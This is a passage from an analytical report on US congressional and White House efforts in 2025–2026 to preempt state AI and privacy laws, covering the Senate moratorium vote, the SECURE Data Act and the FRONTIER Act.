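The Senate voted 99–1 on 1 July to strike the moratorium, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Inside Privacy identifies Thom Tillis of North Carolina as the only senator to vote no, so Cruz must have voted to strike his own provision. The margin probably overstates the opposition to preemption, because supporters had little to gain by voting for a losing provision after the compromise collapsed. Trump signed the budget bill on 4 July without the moratorium, and Guthrie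 promised to keep working for state preemption.

### The defense bill

In September Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, introduced a stand-alone bill, the American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). Its stated purposes were to establish a national framework for AI, create a federal plan to carry it out, and temporarily bar certain state laws. Republican leaders, however, looked to attach preemption to a bill that Congress had to pass anyway. On 17 November Scalise, who had helped stop APRA in June 2024, said the House was "looking at" the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill, as Lima-Strong reported in *It's Back. Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight* (2025). Scalise and David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, led the effort, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt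 State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025).

It is hard to say exactly which state laws the proposal would have blocked, because its backers never published a text. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2025) reported on 21 November that several versions were circulating. One proposed limited preemption. Another copied California's new AI law, which requires transparency and reporting, and would have replaced state rules with a federal one. Two weeks later, Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) described the failed proposal as overriding most state AI laws without any additional federal regulatory framework. The drafts may have changed in between, or the California version may never have had much support.

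The defense bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, so Republicans could not pass it alone as they had the budget. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, called the moratorium a "poison pill" and promised to block it. The leaders of the two Armed Services committees were wary of risking their bill over the issue. On 1 December the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, told reporters that nobody had yet brought the proposal to the leadership level (S&P Global, 2025). The next day Scalise gave up on putting preemption in the defense bill, telling reporters that the bill "wasn't the best place" for it and that Republicans were looking at others (Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress*, 2025). The Senate approved the final bill, without preemption, on 17 December.

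### The December executive order

Trump had been calling since November for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes." A president cannot enact such a standard or repeal state laws, so the White House planned to pressure states in other ways. Duball's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam* described a draft order that leaked on 19 November. The draft directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, on the grounds that they unconstitutionally regulated interstate commerce or conflicted with existing federal rules. The Commerce Department would help choose which laws to challenge. States with AI laws could lose broadband money, as under Cruz's proposal, unless they agreed not to enforce those laws.

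The draft criticized provisions of Colorado's AI law and of California's new transparency law. The draft's effect on privacy laws was less certain. California's privacy agency had by then completed its automated decision-making rules, and its director, Tom Kemp, warned that the federal proposals would take away rights Californians already had.

In return, the draft offered only first steps toward federal rules. The Federal Communications Commission would consider a reporting and disclosure standard for AI models, and the FTC would issue a policy statement explaining how existing federal law overrides state laws on deception. Neither would have given people the right to opt out of automated decisions or to sue.

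In December, Trump issued an order that again called for a national standard. The order did not have the force of law, as PYMNTS noted, so state AI laws remained in effect unless a court struck them down or a state backed off to keep its funding. Only Congress could override them directly, and Axios' *Trump AI plan urges Congress to overrule states* (2026) reported in March that the White House had asked lawmakers to do so.

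### Offers to pair AI preemption with other laws

In 2025, Blackburn came closest to APRA's bargain. When she announced her deal with Cruz in June, she said she looked forward to working with him in the coming months on the Kids Online Safety Act and an online privacy framework. The deal's text included neither, and it exempted some state protections without creating federal ones. Two days after the announcement, Axios (2025) published her reasons for abandoning the deal. She now argued that states should keep their powers until Congress passed "federally preemptive legislation like the Kids Online Safety Act and an online privacy framework."

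Her first statement expressed a hope, but her second set a condition that states would give up authority only after federal protections existed. Cruz's plan would have paused state laws first and left Congress to act later. Nobody drafted a bill on her terms that summer. IAPP reported that her reversal had frustrated the leaders of both commerce committees, making the Kids Online Safety Act less likely to advance. It also raised the possibility that the moratorium would return alongside federal AI policies, but that deal would have covered only AI law, not privacy.

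Guthrie was pursuing AI preemption and a privacy law separately. In December 2025 his committee planned to finish its children's bills first and take up general privacy legislation in spring 2026, according to Biometric Update's *US House committee signals comprehensive privacy push next spring* (2025). The Republican privacy bill came out that April, and committee staff presented it as a fresh start (Axios' *Hill Republicans give federal data privacy another go*, 2026). Cruz and Scalise therefore had no privacy bill ready to offer in exchange when they were seeking votes for AI preemption.

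A House subcommittee advanced 18 child online safety bills on 11 December, as Hendrix (2025) reported in *US House Subcommittee Advances 18 Child Online Safety Bills*. They included a House version of the Kids Online Safety Act with its own preemption clause. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the House draft would stop states from enacting or enforcing related laws, and that it left out the Senate version's duty of care. The clause was separate from AI preemption because it concerned state laws on the subjects of the children's bill, not state AI laws in general.

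Some Republicans hoped that the children's package could carry AI preemption through Congress. Public Knowledge, a digital-rights group, objected in *The House Throws Spaghetti at the Wall* that lawmakers opposed the moratorium for many reasons besides children's safety, including concerns about employment, discrimination and surveillance. PYMNTS found after the December order that Republicans had no strategy yet for winning the seven Democratic votes they would need in the Senate. The pairing was still only a plan, and no published text contained both measures. By June 2026, Blackburn was leading negotiations in which the White House sought preemption of some state AI laws in exchange for supporting measures such as the Kids Online Safety Act, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

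This record is slightly incomplete because the drafts for the defense bill are unpublished. Axios reported that one of them borrowed from California's AI law, but its reporting did not mention a privacy law in any of them. The main proposals compare with APRA as follows.

| Proposal | State law displaced | Federal rules supplied | Private suits | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APRA, 2024 | Laws "covered by" the Act, apart from a long preserved-law list | General privacy rights; algorithm rules until June 2024 | Yes, for some violations | Permanent |
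| House moratorium, May 2025 | Enforcement of most AI and automated decision-making laws | None | No new right | Ten years |
| Cruz–Blackburn text, June 2025 | Similar laws in states taking the broadband money, with conditional exemptions | None | No new right for individuals; companies could probably sue states | Five years |
| Defense-bill proposal, November–December 2025 | Most state AI laws, as Axios described it | Unclear; one draft copied California's AI law | Unknown | Unknown |
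| Executive order, December 2025 | None directly; the November draft relied on lawsuits and funding conditions | No binding rules; the draft proposed work on a disclosure standard | No new right | Until revoked |

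## The lessons drawn from 2024 and the separate bills of 2026

The privacy working group's February 2025 questions drew more than 250 written responses, according to Workforce Bulletin's *One Nation One Privacy Law GOP Introduces Federal Privacy Legislation*. Those responses and the policy papers that followed the defeat of the AI moratorium differ on what Congress should learn from its failure to pass a privacy law. Only some of them mention APRA, and most of those praise or criticize its provisions without explaining why it failed. In 2026, House members addressed privacy and AI preemption in separate bills. The privacy bill had only Republican sponsors, while the AI bill had sponsors from both parties. Neither had become law by early December.

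### Preemption in exchange for federal protections

In *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a report for the left-leaning Center for American Progress, Alvarez (2025) argued that any preemption of state AI law should come with "meaningful and enforceable federal protections." She named ADPPA and APRA as better models than the moratorium because they would have created federal privacy standards and preempted only some state laws. Her argument fits the April 2024 draft of APRA better than the version introduced in June, which no longer had the algorithm rules.

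Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) made a similar argument based on older technologies in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. They found that Congress rarely preempts state law without a federal replacement. In the late 1980s, for example, many states were considering their own nutrition labels, and food manufacturers asked Congress for a single rule. Congress wrote a demanding one, which states could enforce but not change. Fu and Phillips-Robins also cited the Supreme Court's holding that Congress cannot simply forbid states to legislate in a field, and must also regulate the private parties involved. A moratorium with no federal rules behind it might therefore not survive in court.

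APRA did offer federal protections and still failed. Fu and Phillips-Robins, who were not writing about APRA, think compromise is most likely when an industry fears a growing number of state rules more than any single federal one. This may explain APRA's failure, because the business groups that met Republican leadership aides in June 2024 apparently preferred the state laws to a national law that allowed private suits.

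Alvarez blamed companies for this, arguing that they had opposed the privacy bills that would have given them uniform rules and then complained about the patchwork of state laws. The June 2024 meeting supports her argument, but California officials and civil-rights groups also opposed the 2024 bill.

### Private suits

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted a federal law with strong preemption and no private suits. Its reply to the working group, *Comments on Request for Information to Explore Data Privacy and Security Framework* (2025), recommended the model adopted by Virginia, Texas, Kentucky and other states, in which only government agencies enforce the law. Its *Statement for the Record* (2026) argued against private suits on the grounds that settlements benefit lawyers more than consumers and that courts in different districts may interpret the same law differently. It also counted more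 than 4,000 suits that applied state wiretapping laws, written for telephone eavesdropping, to cookies and other common website tools.

Both the Chamber and the Consumer Choice Center, an advocacy group, criticized APRA by name. The Chamber told a Senate subcommittee in May 2024 that the draft relied on the "private trial bar" for enforcement (U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Senate Commerce Committee Hearing Letter* (2024)). Consumer Choice Center's *A Consumer-Focused National Data Privacy Framework* called APRA's private right of action "unheard of in any other global privacy bill." That is wrong, since ADPPA had one and the European Union's privacy law lets people claim compensation in court.

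These are objections to the suits themselves. The claim that the suits lost APRA Republican votes comes from what Republican leaders said in 2024, and the evidence for it is strong. It is less clear that a bill without them could pass. The Chamber pointed out that 20 states had adopted its preferred model by June 2026, with the votes of 1,119 Democratic and 1,449 Republican legislators. Many Democrats will evidently support a privacy law that individuals cannot enforce. But those state laws mostly added rights where residents had few, whereas a federal law that barred stronger state laws could remove rights that people in Illinois and California already have.

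The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) told the working group that agencies cannot police data collection alone. It said that only Texas and California had by then brought enforcement actions under their general privacy laws, and that both had staff dedicated to privacy. In Illinois, private lawsuits under the state's biometric privacy law had forced the facial recognition company Clearview AI to stop selling its system to private companies. EPIC cited ADPPA and APRA as precedents for letting federal agencies, states and individuals all enforce the law.

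### Civil-rights rules

EPIC also asked for a ban on discriminatory uses of personal data, in nearly the same words as Section 13 of APRA's April draft. It did not blame the bill's failure on the removal of that section, but 56 groups had written to the committee in June 2024 refusing to support APRA without it. Their letter probably did not cause the cancelled markup, but it was a warning that a later bill without such rules would struggle to win civil-society support.

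Restoring the section might not have satisfied EPIC, which considered a weak federal privacy law worse than none and wanted states to remain free to pass stronger laws on both privacy and AI. It listed nine federal privacy and consumer laws that let states add stronger protections, though one of them, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, preempts state law on some subjects.

### Preempting AI rules early

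Obernolte did not want a patchwork of state AI laws like the one for privacy. Jung (2025) argued for preemption at greater length in *Comments of TechFreedom*, which the think tank submitted to the working group. He reasoned that companies offer AI services nationwide, so one state's rule affects all of them. Eighteen new AI laws had taken effect in California in January 2025 alone, and some allowed private suits. Jung also thought federal regulators would have more expertise than state officials, judges and juries.

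Jung wanted the privacy law itself to preempt state AI rules, including those on automated decision-making. In return, Congress would regulate AI companies' use of data only where it caused concrete harm to privacy. His comments are evidence of frustration with state laws in general, but they don't explain APRA's failure because he did not mention that bill.

Alvarez drew the opposite conclusion from the same history. She wrote that state legislators had moved quickly on AI because they had watched Congress spend years on privacy without passing a law. She argued that if Congress now blocked the states and then failed to agree on its own rules, people would have neither state nor federal rules to protect them.

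Fu and Phillips-Robins objected to the timing. They thought preemption works best after state laws have begun to conflict but before they become entrenched, and in September 2025 they did not think state AI laws had reached that point. Forty-one states had passed 107 AI laws in 2024, but most were narrow. Twenty-two states, for instance, had banned the use of AI to make sexual images of children or of people who had not consented. Only Colorado had placed broad duties on AI developers. Congress could also act quickly if a state went too far, as it did when it overrode Vermont's labeling law for genetically modified food within a month of the law taking effect.

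In May 2026 Colorado's governor signed a lighter replacement for the state's law, based on notice to consumers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). This fits the view that a state with an outlier law may correct it before Congress has to step in. But Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had sued over the original law, so federal pressure may have contributed.

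### One bill or several

A bill that joins two disputed subjects can draw the opponents of both. Castor had this worry about APRA and the children's bills in 2024, and Public Knowledge made a related point about AI preemption and the children's package in 2025. Neither was discussing a bill that joined AI preemption to a general privacy law.

Blackburn's condition of July 2025, that federal children's and privacy laws pass before AI preemption, came closest to a reply because it gave her side something to gain from a trade. Jung proposed putting privacy and AI preemption in one law but did not discuss who would vote for it.

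A trade works only if each side wants something that the other can give up. Privacy and AI preemption are hard to trade for each other because much the same people are on each side of both. Business groups want national rules on both subjects, while civil-society groups and many state officials want states to be free to exceed them. Children's online safety, by contrast, has strong supporters, including Blackburn, who might accept some AI preemption to get it. This may be why the White House talks in June 2026 paired AI preemption with children's bills rather than with general privacy legislation, though the participants have not given that reason.

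### The SECURE Data Act

John Joyce introduced the working group's bill, the SECURE Data Act (H.R. 8413), in April 2026. It would let people see, correct and delete their data, and opt out of its sale, targeted advertising, and profiling used for decisions with legal effects. Companies would need consent to process sensitive data. The FTC and state attorneys general would enforce the law, and individuals could not sue.

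The SECURE Data Act's preemption clause was stronger than APRA's. Zweifel-Keegan and Botero wrote in *SECURE Data Act*, an IAPP analysis, that the clause would displace any state law that "relates to" the bill's provisions. They expected this to cover general state privacy laws, state data broker registries, and possibly some industry-specific laws.

The Chamber, which endorsed the bill, explained the change by criticizing APRA's phrase "covered by." In *CSX Transportation v. Easterwood*, a 1993 railroad case, the Supreme Court said that federal rules "cover" a subject only if they "substantially subsume the subject matter of the relevant state law." The Chamber concluded that under this test Congress would have to write every state's obligations into a federal law to displace them all. States could also pass new kinds of rules that the federal law had not anticipated. The Chamber's argument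 supports the narrow reading of APRA, under which California's opt-out from automated decisions would have survived. Under "relates to," the federal law could displace a state rule without containing such a close counterpart. The Supreme Court has read similar wording in the 1978 airline deregulation law broadly.

The SECURE Data Act partly addressed the working group's question about state AI rules. California had finished its rules on automated decision-making, and the Chamber cited an official estimate that these and related privacy rules would cost businesses at least $4.8 billion over ten years. The bill would probably replace the automated decision-making rules with the federal opt-out, since they relate to its own rules on profiling. The opt-out is more than the moratorium offered, but people in states with stronger rules could still lose protection.

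At a House subcommittee hearing on 3 June, Pallone called the preemption "sweeping" and said it would end Maryland's ban on selling sensitive data, California's one-step system for deleting data from every broker, and state laws on civil rights and children's safety (Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026)). The bill's own protection against discrimination was modest. The Chamber said it prohibited companies from using personal data to discriminate illegally, which suggests a ban on conduct that other laws already forbid.

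Caitriona Fitzgerald of EPIC told the subcommittee that the bill was also weaker than its bipartisan predecessors on data minimization, the principle that companies should collect only the data they need. The bill would let companies collect whatever was reasonably necessary for the purposes they disclosed, so a company could collect more by disclosing more purposes. EPIC had praised APRA for tying collection to the product or service a customer asked for, a standard Maryland then used as a model.

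StateScoop's *SECURE Data Act* reported that committee members divided along party lines. Republicans were generally supportive, but Kat Cammack of Florida wanted people's data shared only if they opted in, and Cliff Bentz of Oregon doubted that clicking "yes" on a long policy amounts to real consent. All nine sponsors were Republicans, according to *SECURE Data Act* (2026) from the legislative tracking service LegiScan.

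Dropping private suits and strengthening preemption won over the Chamber, which had opposed APRA, but not Democrats. The new bill also had weaker limits on data collection than the April 2024 draft and no separate algorithm assessments, so it is hard to say which change mattered most to Democrats.

### The Great American AI Act

The day after the hearing, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, joined two more members from each party in releasing a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years but leave in place state laws on how people use or deploy AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Fu and Phillips-Robins had made the same distinction and found the case for federal rules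 strongest in model development.

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. The draft defined these as foreseeable risks of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. Violations of its safety rules could cost $1 million a day. Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, with state attorneys general enforcing the new standards. The bill would also displace California's requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data.

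| | SECURE Data Act | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|
| State law displaced | Any law that "relates to" the bill's provisions | Laws specifically on AI development, for three years |
| Enforcement | FTC and state attorneys general; no private suits | Penalties up to $1 million a day; state attorneys general keep a role |
| Discrimination and algorithms | Ban on illegal discrimination using personal data; opt-out from some profiling | Rules on catastrophic risk; state laws on the use of AI remain |
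| Sponsors | Nine Republicans | Three Republicans, three Democrats |

The AI draft displaced less state law than the moratorium, put real duties on companies, and had the bipartisan support that the privacy bill lacked. This is some evidence for Alvarez's view that preemption needs federal protections in return. But the difference in support may also reflect who wrote the bills, since Obernolte and Trahan wrote the AI draft together, while an all-Republican group wrote the privacy bill.

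Critics still objected despite the federal protections. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called preemption a "generational mistake" because it would turn state protections into a federal ceiling. His group had already begun an advertising campaign in Massachusetts to pressure Trahan. Industry, civil-society and labor groups all opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The draft covered workforce policy, education and research as well as safety, which gave more groups a reason to object.

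On 23 July the same six members introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill developed from the larger draft. It focused on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for the most advanced models. In Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Scott Peters, a California Democrat, credited outside comments with improving the bill and warned that the "window to get AI policy right is closing". ARI also thought the bill better than the draft, but still wanted "critical changes" (*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026)).

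Obernolte was well placed to combine the privacy and AI bills. The privacy bill, U.S. Congress' *Securing and Establishing Consumer Uniform Rights and Enforcement over Data Act* (2026), lists him as a sponsor. But his announcement of the FRONTIER Act did not mention privacy legislation, and the two bills remained separate.

### The White House and the end of the session

On 20 March the White House sent Congress recommendations that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" on AI. Broadband Breakfast reported that EPIC considered them "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". In July the FTC proposed a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicted with federal regulation. EPIC replied that the agency had no power to preempt state law.

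Some privacy provisions advanced instead as part of the children's bills that the White House wanted to trade for AI preemption. On 22 June leading House members announced a bipartisan agreement on children's online safety that included provisions on privacy and data brokers, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids’ internet safety bill* (2026). Its changes to the bill were meant to address Democrats' concerns about privacy and state laws. The two parties could evidently agree on some privacy rules in a narrower bill, even while divided over the SECURE Data Act.

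The SECURE Data Act was still before the Energy and Commerce Committee at the end of August. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that by mid-September 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act may not have been among the 11, since LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed it on 9 September as pending in Energy and Commerce.

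In its July form, the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from placing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in its three areas of transparency, audits and incident reporting. It preserved generally applicable laws, protections for minors, and rules for those who deploy or use AI. On 19 November Trahan called for "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. This would meet Carson's main complaint but weaken the sponsors' July promise to developers of a single national standard. Developers and states would also probably fight in court over which state laws count as more protective.

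Democrats won control of both chambers in the November elections, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). Any bill the outgoing Congress does not pass will expire on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors of both measures would have to reintroduce them. To become law, the new versions would need Democratic support and, unless Congress could override a veto, President Trump's agreement.
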